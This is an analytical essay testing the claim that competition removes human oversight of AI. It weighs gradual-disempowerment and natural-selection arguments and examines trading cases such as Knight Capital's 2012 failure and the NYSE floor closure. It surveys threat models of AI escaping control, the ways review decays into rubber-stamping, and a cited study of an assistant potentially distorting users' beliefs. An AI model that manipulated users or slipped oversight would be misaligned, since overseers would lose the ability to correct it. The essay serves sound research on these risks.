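# Does competition strip human oversight from organizations that use AI?

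## The claim that competition removes human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement that lets a person check, change or stop an automated system's decisions. A lender may have staff read the loan decisions its software proposes. A social network may let users appeal to a person after software deletes a post. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, and AI companies tell their customers to check what the systems produce.

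The competition claim is that organizations keeping strict human oversight of AI lose ground to rivals that drop it, until only those rivals are still in business. Several writers on AI risk expect this to happen even if nobody wants it. They argue that paying people to check AI makes an organization slower and more expensive to run, so customers and investors move to rivals that don't. If the claim is right, careful managers cannot save oversight, because they will lose their jobs or their employer will fail. Better-behaved AI would not save it either, since the argument also applies to systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

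### Who makes the claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. Section 2.4.1 lists competitive pressure first among the incentives that would push firms to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make faster and better decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources as they improve across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then likely be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps unable to compete at all. The executive summary states without hedging that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who do not. In section 2.4.1, Kulveit and colleagues do not name a company to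 which this has happened or quantify the disadvantage.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had already described this process in more steps. In a scenario that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, people at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, the company ends the checks "in the name of efficiency". It then gives the AI larger and vaguer jobs, with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to give AI this much control lose to competitors that do.

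The scenario rests on a general argument about evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions natural selection needs: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, and that competition will therefore favor whichever systems spread best, including ones that slip out of human control. His historical evidence is that researchers gave up programs whose rules a person could read, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands. This shows that researchers chose performance over transparency when building AI, but it is weak evidence about whether a bank that keeps its loan officers loses customers.

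*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), so the claim has fewer independent sources than a list of citations would suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds a reason to expect the loss of oversight to be permanent. It argues that once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI just to keep up, its people lose the skills to take over again, and the cost of switching the systems off keeps growing. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, states the claim as an extra assumption that he thought Kulveit and colleagues had left implicit: whoever refuses to let AI systems act on their own will lose to whoever allows it, unless coordination stops the race.

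### What counts as oversight

An organization can lose one kind of oversight and keep another. The strictest kind is approval of each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. A lender that works this way issues no loan until an employee approves it. Under review of exceptions, the software decides ordinary applications without human involvement (straight-through processing) and passes only unusual ones to staff. Under monitoring with a stop control, known as having a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With only a right of appeal, nobody reviews a decision until an applicant complains. Appeals catch only the mistakes that someone notices and objects to, and a borrower who was given a loan by mistake is unlikely to appeal.

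*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a looser arrangement, in which a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, and therefore sees harm to individuals late. The same work ranks human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume of decisions is high.

Human oversight is effective when a person's review changes outcomes in the cases where the system is wrong. If the person formally signs off but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result, the oversight is nominal, or rubber-stamping, even though it looks the same on an organization chart.

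*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains how human review can become a formality when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Users who have to approve prompt after prompt stop reading them. People also accept a machine's suggestions when they are wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Long use of the system also erodes the skills reviewers need to spot its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less ready its operator is to step in. The 2026 paper is a position paper that argues oversight is weakening but does not measure the change. None of these effects requires competition. They can also occur in a monopoly, so a review process that has become a formality is not by itself evidence that competition removes oversight.

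### When a reviewer pays for himself

A firm that cares only about money keeps a reviewer when

e × d × L > c + w

The left side is what review saves on an average decision, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss per error that the firm itself bears. The right side is what review costs, where c is the cost of one review and w is the cost of the delay plus the cost of overriding correct decisions.

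Suppose a lender's software gets 1% of loans wrong, and each error costs the lender $1,000. A human reviewer checks every loan, at $3 per loan in wages, and catches 40% of the errors. Delay costs nothing. In 10,000 loans there are 100 errors, and the reviewer catches 40 of them. This saves the lender $40,000 for $30,000 in wages, so the lender keeps the reviewer.

Now suppose the software improves and gets only 0.5% of loans wrong. The same reviewer, working just as well, catches 20 errors in 10,000 loans. Review now saves $2 per loan but still costs $3, so the lender removes the reviewer. At the current L, review is worth its cost only if the software's error rate is above 0.75%. Then a court decides that the lender must compensate wronged customers, which doubles L to $2,000. Review saves $4 per loan again, so the lender brings the reviewer back, even though the software's error rate is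 still 0.5%.

This arithmetic matches Hendrycks's scenario, in which checks that rarely find anything stop being worthwhile. But the other terms can also change, and not all of them change in ways that make checks less worthwhile.

- **The share of errors caught.** If Mitchell and colleagues are right, d falls as people get used to a system that rarely errs. Suppose it drops from 40% to 20% while the error rate halves. Review then saves $1 per loan, and L would have to more than triple, rather than rise by half, before the reviewer paid for himself again.
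- **Who bears the loss.** L counts only the firm's own loss. If borrowers bear $900 of every $1,000, then L is $100 and the lender keeps a reviewer only while the software gets more than 7.5% of loans wrong. Review can be well worth having for society and still be a waste of money for the firm.
- **The size of the decisions.** Firms give better systems bigger jobs. A system that errs once in a thousand decisions, each error costing $20,000, makes a 40% reviewer worth $8 per decision, twice what he was worth at the start. Bigger jobs also take longer to check, so c rises as well, and no general argument settles which rises faster.
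- **Delay.** Where a second's wait loses the sale, w alone can exceed anything that a reviewer saves.

The inequality doesn't depend on whether a firm has rivals, so a monopolist would make the same calculation and dismiss the same reviewer. Competition affects what happens afterwards to a firm that keeps reviewers who cost more than they save. At an error rate of 0.5%, review costs our lender a net $1 per loan. Keeping the reviewers would take half its profit if it earns $2 per loan, but would barely matter if it earns $200. Where review saves more than it costs, competition puts the firm that dropped it at a disadvantage.

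The competition claim therefore needs two premises. The first is that as AI improves, the inequality fails for more and more decisions. The second is that the shortfall is large enough, relative to the firm's profit margin, to make holdouts shrink or give in. The sources argue for the first premise from the speed, scale and falling cost of AI, but they mostly assume the second.

### Three routes to the same loss

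Human oversight could disappear from an industry through selection, as when lenders without reviewers grow and those with reviewers shrink or close. It could also disappear through change within firms, if existing lenders stop using reviewers because they are copying a rival or because a manager wants to cut costs. Or the law could change to make a previously required review optional.

The sources describe these routes without distinguishing them. Hendrycks describes within-firm change when he writes of a company that ends its checks for efficiency, and when he expects companies with less capable designs to copy better ones. His example of selection is holdouts who lose to their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe the legal route, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which lets them grow wealthier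 still.

Distinguishing selection between firms from change within them matters for evidence, and economists can measure how much each contributes to an industry's change. A bank that dismisses reviewers to meet a budget target has removed oversight without being beaten by a competitor. If its managers would have done the same without any competitors, the case should be classed as cost-cutting. The different ways of losing oversight also call for different remedies. A legal duty to keep human review that binds every lender equally removes the advantage of dropping it, at least within one country, but does not prevent a legislature from repealing the duty.

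A legal duty can also leave a firm with a nominal reviewer. If the law requires a reviewer but nobody measures how many errors that person catches, the cheapest way to comply is to keep c as low as possible, with a quick glance and a signature. Mowshowitz expects this. He doubts that mandatory oversight would survive competition between countries, and he asks what use a reviewer is who cannot follow the decision and expects to lose the job for slowing things down.

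### Objections and replies

In their paper *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that much follows from this, since dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected most dogs for meekness and do not breed those that bite people. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but selection by someone with a purpose produces the traits that person wants. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so in their terms the systems are domesticated, and the market rewards those that serve their users.

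They support this with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety above all, regulators set standards, and accidents are ruinous. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competing operators would neglect safety. The airline example is stronger. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) says that, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, the nuclear record is mainly due to public fear of radiation. Such fear influences safety more through politics than through customers choosing between reactors.

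Boudry and Friederich argue against a different claim, the prediction that AI systems will evolve to be selfish and power-hungry. Even if the systems are obedient, the people who review their work can still lose their jobs to them. A defender of the competition claim can also reply that the appeal to domestication assumes what is in dispute, because domestication lasts only as long as people control which systems spread, and the breeders here are companies competing with one another. Boudry and Friederich grant that systems which "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision would be dangerous.

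Their airline example does show where the claim should fail, however. Passengers, regulators and courts all raise L for an airline. A crash is public, and the airline pays for it. But when software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may never find out about the mistake. On this reading, competition protects oversight where errors are visible and expensive to the firm, and erodes it where errors are hidden or harm somebody else. This rule seems to me too general to hold without exceptions, but it is a better starting point than the claim that competition always removes oversight.

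The economist Tyler Cowen objects instead to the lack of formal models. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from verbal argument when biology and economics are full of formal models. He said any model should include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and their ability to give AI systems incentives through contracts, as employers do with staff whose effort they cannot fully observe. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the same blog, he called the argument of Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter ones he had seen but was still "very far from convinced". He expected AI to stay decentralized, with lasting checks and balances, and saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people.

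The objection about collusion is mistaken because, as Mowshowitz replied, the scenario doesn't require any. Each firm gives up control separately because its rivals do. The request for a model was fair, and defenders of the claim can now cite several.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result is constrained by limited human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people have time to check therefore widens, and for a growing range of work it becomes privately rational to deploy unverified systems. The supply of reviewers also shrinks, because firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts and the experts' knowledge becomes training data. In the inequality, c rises relative to everything else and d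 falls.

That result follows largely from the model's assumptions, since a gap will appear if one cost collapses and the other cannot. The paper also only partly supports the competition claim. Catalini and colleagues advise companies to treat verification as a production technology and possibly their most defensible advantage, because customers will pay for results they can trust. They think liability rules could keep reckless firms from outcompeting safe ones.

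*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a race to automate jobs that is similar in structure to the claimed race to drop oversight. Each firm automates because it keeps the savings, while the sales lost when laid-off workers spend less are spread across every firm. The race is worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. If oversight follows the same pattern, it should disappear first where many small firms compete, and dominant firms should be able to keep it longer.

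*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) partly supports both sides of the debate over checks and balances. In its model, AI systems that compete for human cooperation bid up the share that humans receive, much as Cowen would expect. But once AI no longer depends on people, the value of their cooperation falls to zero, however many systems are competing.

Cowen's two assumptions also offer less protection than they seem to. A contract that rewards results works only if someone can tell a good result from one that merely looks good, which brings back the cost of checking. People may also like systems that take decisions away from them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most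 common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate user feedback data, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion more often than usual. The study covers individuals in private chats, so it cannot show what competition does to organizations.

### What to look for in the cases

Hendrycks writes that his main concern is future AI, and Kulveit and colleagues tie their prediction to systems that keep getting more capable across many kinds of work. Past and present cases can therefore test the mechanism but not the end state. A company that brings staff back because its chatbot gave bad answers does not refute either argument, because e was still high and the inequality implies keeping the reviewer in that case. But "the AI was not good enough yet" can excuse any failed prediction, so the most useful cases are those in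 which the software already did the job at least as well as the people checking it.

If the competition claim is right, firms that keep strict oversight should lose market share or copy the rivals that dropped it. Oversight should decline fastest where delay is expensive, where margins are thin and where people outside the firm bear the harm from its mistakes. Where the law requires a human reviewer, firms would probably reduce the review to a formality or press for repeal.

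Several findings would count against the claim. Firms with effective oversight might keep their market share for years against rivals without it, in a market where the software works well. Public agencies and monopolies might drop human review as quickly as firms with many rivals, in which case cost would explain the loss without competition. Oversight might return because customers or insurers demand it, without a law requiring it, and the firms that restore it might do no worse than those that don't. A legal duty of oversight might keep reviewers catching errors at a steady rate without causing firms to lose business to competitors in countries that have no such duty.

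## High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within microseconds (millionths of a second) of seeing new prices. The firms trade mostly with their own money and make a very large number of trades, earning very little on each. Competition should be more likely to remove human oversight here than in almost any other industry, because a firm that stops to check a trade loses it to a rival.

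Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Most markets are now almost entirely electronic. Professional trading without algorithms has become an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator.

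### A race for an out-of-date price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that quote a buying price and a slightly higher selling price and earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a market maker in London offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. Share-index futures then jump in Chicago, and every firm that watches both markets can work out that the shares are now worth £10.02. The £10.00 offer is now a stale quote, and firms race to reach it first.

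1. The market maker's computer sends the exchange a message cancelling the offer.
2. Rival firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.00. They usually mark these orders to expire at once if the shares have gone.
3. The exchange processes the messages for each share one at a time, in the order in which it receives them.
4. If the cancellation comes first, the rivals get nothing. If a rival's order comes first, that firm gains £20 at the market maker's expense, and everyone else gets a message that they were too late.

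Economists call this latency arbitrage. In a 2015 theoretical paper, Budish and two other economists showed that somebody profits from it even if every firm sees the news at the same time and has identical equipment, because the exchange still has to process one message first. Firms therefore pay for microwave links, specialized hardware and space beside the exchange's computers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm must buy speed to avoid losing to the others and investors pay for it through the bid-ask spread.

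Suppose a person has to approve each order in step 2. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, found that some automated firms took half a second to react, which they call slow for a machine but still fast by human standards. In the London races described below, the winner's median lead was 46 microseconds, and half a second is more than 10,000 times as long.

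If a person had to approve each order, the race would be over before the reviewer had read it. The delay (w in the previous section's inequality) would therefore cost the firm the full value of the race, which averaged about £2 in London. The reviewer's wages would be a much smaller cost, since a ten-second approval at £72 an hour costs 20p. Market makers have the same problem in step 1, because rivals will have taken the stale offer before anyone can approve its cancellation.

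A person may not see the current price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that firms that paid for direct feeds from US stock exchanges saw a new quote within tens of microseconds, while users of the public consolidated feed saw it after about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016. The public feed has since become faster.

### What the London data showed

Ordinary market data cannot show how common these races are, because failed orders leave no record in the order book. Aquilina and his co-authors, two of whom worked at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used the regulator's legal powers to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including notices that an order had failed. They had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest listed British companies.

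The researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants sent the exchange messages about the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this limit at the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the fastest reaction by any trader in the data, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

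The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, well below the median of 46. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

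Other traders pay for this, though not much on each trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of trading outside races, or about 53p on £10,000. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so they calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. Extrapolating from nine weeks of data on one exchange, they estimate the amount at stake in races across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last.

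The London data are eleven years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that orders for Chicago futures also arrive within microseconds of each other, and gives races as the leading explanation. But Chicago's public data leave out failed orders, so they cannot confirm that races are the cause.

Electronic trading made trading cheaper, so customers had good reason to leave slower intermediaries. The last few microseconds of speed, however, mostly decide which firm collects the £2. The races also depend on exchanges' choice to process orders continuously and one at a time. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and match them together in an auction, which would remove the reward for being a microsecond faster. This would not bring back human approval unless the interval were long enough for someone to read an order. Aquilina and colleagues point out that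 the fastest firms also have a strong incentive to keep the present design. That resembles the legal route to losing oversight that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Speed and a firm's earnings

Six firms won 82% of the London races, but slower participants were still in the market. Participants outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that traders took in races. Aquilina and colleagues show in theory that a slow firm can stay in the market even if it loses every race over its own quotes, as long as the spread it earns on other trades is wide enough to cover the losses.

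Baron and his co-authors tested directly whether faster firms do better. They followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, using regulatory records that named the parties to every trade. They measured each firm's speed by its fastest reactions, timed from when someone else accepted one of its standing offers to when the firm placed an active order. By this measure, the leading firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

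A firm's speed relative to its rivals mattered more than its absolute speed. The five fastest firms, and above all the single fastest, earned much more than the rest. They did not earn more per krona traded, so their advantage came from winning more trades. To check whether speed caused the difference, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to its computers. Firms that then moved up the speed ranking earned more. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but firms chose whether to buy the upgrade, and those best placed to profit from it may have been the most likely to buy it.

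These figures are revenues, because the records did not include operating costs. Baron and colleagues found no sign in the public accounts of five trading firms that higher revenues came with higher costs, so they treat revenue as a good proxy for profit. However, five firms is a small sample for an industry where speed is expensive.

They also found the selection that the competition claim predicts. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave, and revenues stayed concentrated in a few firms for all five years. An earlier study by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko likewise found that new entrants tended to underperform and exit. But only about half of the firms reacted nearly as fast as the fastest. The firms' average reaction time stayed near 25 milliseconds throughout, so a firm could stay in business without relying on being first.

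All 16 firms were already high-frequency traders, so the study shows faster software beating slower software. It does not compare firms that kept human approval with firms that dropped it. It supports the claim indirectly, because if a few microseconds can move revenue from one machine to another, a person who adds half a second cannot win the same races. The closure of the New York trading floor in 2020 provides a more direct comparison between people and machines.

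### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its failure is the best-documented case of what can go wrong when software trades without approval. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

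Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it set out to install new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

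Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

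SMARS then turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders over about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

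Knight lost more than $460 million, over $10 million a minute, which left it short of regulatory capital. On July 1, 2013, its parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO to form KCG Holdings. In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in what it called its first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Whether Knight paid for too little oversight

Knight Capital lost money through a mistake that more oversight would probably have caught. The trading loss was 38 times the fine, and it fell on Knight's own accounts within an hour. Other investors also got worse prices, but Knight bore a far larger share of the damage than a lender does when it wrongly refuses a loan.

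The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. If the check costs $100 in staff time and catches 40% of such errors, it pays for itself when the chance of a $460 million failure exceeds one in 1.8 million per installation. A firm that cared only about money should have kept a reviewer to do the check.

Yet before the accident, the market had not penalized Knight for lacking such a control. According to the SEC, Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. In October of that year, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. Because competition penalized only the accident, a rival with equally poor controls and better luck would have lost nothing. Where accidents are rare, competition is a slow and unreliable way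 to get firms to keep their reviewers.

Knight still had people overseeing its trading, and its main tool for watching risk relied entirely on human monitoring. The tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them, and its figures arrived late on busy days. One account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight had a person on the loop, but the oversight was nominal. The firm needed automatic limits as well as people with clear instructions about when to disconnect the system.

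### Oversight that the law still requires

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, well before Knight's failure. The rule requires every broker or dealer with direct access to a US exchange to have automatic controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

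Knight's case shows that a firm can complete this process with little effective oversight. In its initial assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. A correctly worded certificate would still have relied on a review that had missed the problem.

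In the EU, the main detailed rules are in RTS 6, a technical standard under the financial markets law MiFID II. RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems before using them and to limit the orders those systems can send. Firms must also monitor trading in real time and have a kill function, which cancels their outstanding orders in an emergency. They must have enough staff with the skills to run these systems and controls, and their compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work.

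These duties are compatible with high-speed trading because people can set limits in advance and a computer can check each order against them before sending it. People can also decide whether to install new code and when to shut a system down. They also still approve some unusual orders. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that ESMA's 2026 guidance covers hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and soft blocks, which hold an order until someone confirms it.

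### How well firms comply

The FCA, which still applies RTS 6 in Britain, reviewed ten trading firms and found that all ten had adequate automatic controls on orders (*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, August 2025). Many required several departments to approve an algorithm before it could trade, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Firms also tried new algorithms with small live trades first. Knight lacked checks of this sort when it installed its code.

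The weaknesses were mostly in the human part of the system. At some firms, the compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms had outdated policies or had not recorded who was responsible for which control, and some tested their software against too few market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator made two firms formally attest that they would improve. The review covered only ten firms and relied heavily on their own assessments and documents, so it is better evidence of whether controls exist than of how many errors they catch.

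ESMA and national regulators carried out a wider review in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic stock markets in 2022. *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (Regulation Tomorrow, July 2025) reported that most firms had built automatic controls into their trading, but that the way they set up and governed those controls differed widely and was "not always robust". ESMA promised further guidance, which it issued in February 2026. In that guidance, which is not binding, ESMA tells firms that buy algorithms from outside suppliers to keep an unconditional power to suspend them, without needing the supplier's consent.

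People no longer approve single trades in the races, but they still control limits, installation and shutdown. Shared rules are probably the main reason this control is so widespread. Checking an order against a limit takes time, so a firm that skipped the check might win more races against rivals that still ran it. Self-interest matters too, since some firms in the FCA's review ran many more tests than the exchanges asked for. The evidence includes no comparable group of unregulated firms, so it cannot show how much of the oversight would remain without the law.

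Other decisions differ from these races in both the pressure to remove human review and the incentive to keep it. An insurer that takes an extra hour over a claim does not lose the customer to a faster rival, so it has much less reason than a trading firm to remove the reviewer. But its mistakes may harm the customer rather than the insurer and stay hidden for years, so it also has less reason to keep one.

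Even in trading, human approval has survived where there is time for it. ESMA says that many firms using algorithms still rely on people to control the process, and gives the example of a trader who must authorize orders before they go to the exchange. It does not say how many firms work this way or how often those traders reject an order.

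## Exchange floor traders and fund managers against automated rivals

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept people on its trading floor after its rivals had gone fully electronic. It is the only one of the 13 registered US stock exchanges that still uses human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). Floor brokers trade there for clients such as investment funds. Designated market makers must keep trading orderly in their assigned stocks, including during the opening and closing auctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) put the number of brokers at a few hundred just before the pandemic, down from about 2,000 a few decades earlier. By then about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic.

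Most floor traders and fund managers do not oversee machines. A broker who holds back part of a large order because buyers seem nervous is contributing skill, but has no power to overrule an algorithm. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) describes market makers running an auction by hand when it looks too complicated for the software, which is the closest the floor comes to oversight. The floor can therefore show whether an organization that keeps people can compete with automated rivals, but it is only indirect evidence about whether human oversight survives.

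### Closing the floor

On March 23, 2020, after two people at the exchange tested positive for Covid-19, NYSE for the first time shut its floor while keeping its electronic market open. Brokers could no longer trade, but market makers continued their work remotely.

Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor was worth. A simple comparison of NYSE before and after would have been useless, because share prices were collapsing at the time and trading became more expensive everywhere. They instead used a difference-in-differences design, with similar stocks listed on the all-electronic Nasdaq exchange as the comparison group:

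effect of closure = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose trading costs rise by 10 basis points for the NYSE stocks and 7 for the Nasdaq stocks. Under this design, 7 of the NYSE stocks' 10 points count as the effect of the pandemic, which hit both groups, and the remaining 3 as the effect of losing the floor.

Market quality got worse for the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq ones. Effective spreads, which compare the price a trader gets with the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes, went up. Pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a stock's price from its estimated value, also went up. The increase in pricing errors was small, at 2% to 6% according to the University at Buffalo, where Roesch works. An error of 10 cents would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

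The 2020 working paper excerpted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* also reported higher volatility. It split the day into half-hours and found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions. Its explanation is that routine work is easy to automate, and providing liquidity is least routine when many orders must be matched at a single price. In the published version, Ringgenberg and colleagues also compare two partial reopenings of the floor and conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

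### Was it the pandemic?

Comparing NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks removes the effect of any shock that hit both exchanges equally, but not of one that hit NYSE companies harder. Such a shock is plausible because many NYSE companies faced broken supply chains, while Nasdaq lists more technology firms. Ringgenberg and colleagues reduce this problem by matching each NYSE stock to a similar Nasdaq one. The reopenings also help, because an effect that changes when people come back is harder to attribute to the pandemic. The time-of-day pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since bad news that arrives overnight would also disturb the opening auction.

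About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned to the NYSE floor on May 26. Some market makers followed on June 17 and could again run auctions by hand, but Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reported that they could not yet accept spoken bids and offers.

*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020), a second study of the same closure, judged the floor less favorably. It looked only at the closing auction, which sets the prices that index funds use. Ordinary traders had to submit their auction orders by 3:50 pm, while floor brokers could enter, change or cancel theirs until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange published a running forecast of the closing price but left out the brokers' orders until 3:55, so everyone else had incomplete information.

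The price forecasts improved while the brokers were gone. By 3:55 the exchange had matched 84% of the auction's eventual volume, up from 56% before the closure, and the gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by about 31%. The floor closure very likely caused these improvements, because there was no comparable change at Nasdaq and they disappeared when the brokers came back.

Hu and Murphy's evidence about closing prices is much less clear. During the closure, the gap between the final auction price and the last ordinary trading price widened by about 4 basis points relative to Nasdaq, and less than half of that increase reversed after the reopening. Hu and Murphy suspect other causes because the reversal was incomplete. They also tested whether closing prices bounced back overnight, which would suggest that the auction had mispriced stocks, and found no significant change.

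The two studies are compatible if brokers and market makers supplied useful judgment and information while the brokers' special access left other traders less informed. The Congressional Research Service called the research on the closure a "mixed picture", which still seems fair. The second study matters for the competition claim because it identifies a reason for NYSE to keep brokers even if they don't improve the market. Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on brokers' late orders brought the exchange $52 million to $101 million in extra revenue in 2018.

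### Did NYSE lose business?

NYSE seems to have lost market share when it had to close its trading floor in 2020. If keeping people on the floor were a serious handicap, it should have gained share. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), a note from the US securities industry's trade association, put NYSE's share of US stock trading at 21.8% in the second quarter of 2020, down 2.5 percentage points from the first. Nasdaq lost 0.3 points and Cboe, another exchange operator, lost 0.7.

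SIFMA concluded that the closure did appear to have an effect, and that the decline reversed in June after the floor reopened. Its figures only loosely support this. Compared with the start of the year, NYSE's share was down 4.1 points on April 29, 2.8 points on May 26, when the first brokers returned, and 1.7 points on June 30. More than half of the recovery had happened by the day the brokers returned. From then to the end of June, NYSE gained 1.1 points, while Nasdaq, which has no floor, gained 2.8. Trading was also moving off the exchanges during these months. The safest conclusion is that NYSE did not visibly benefit from a few weeks without a floor.

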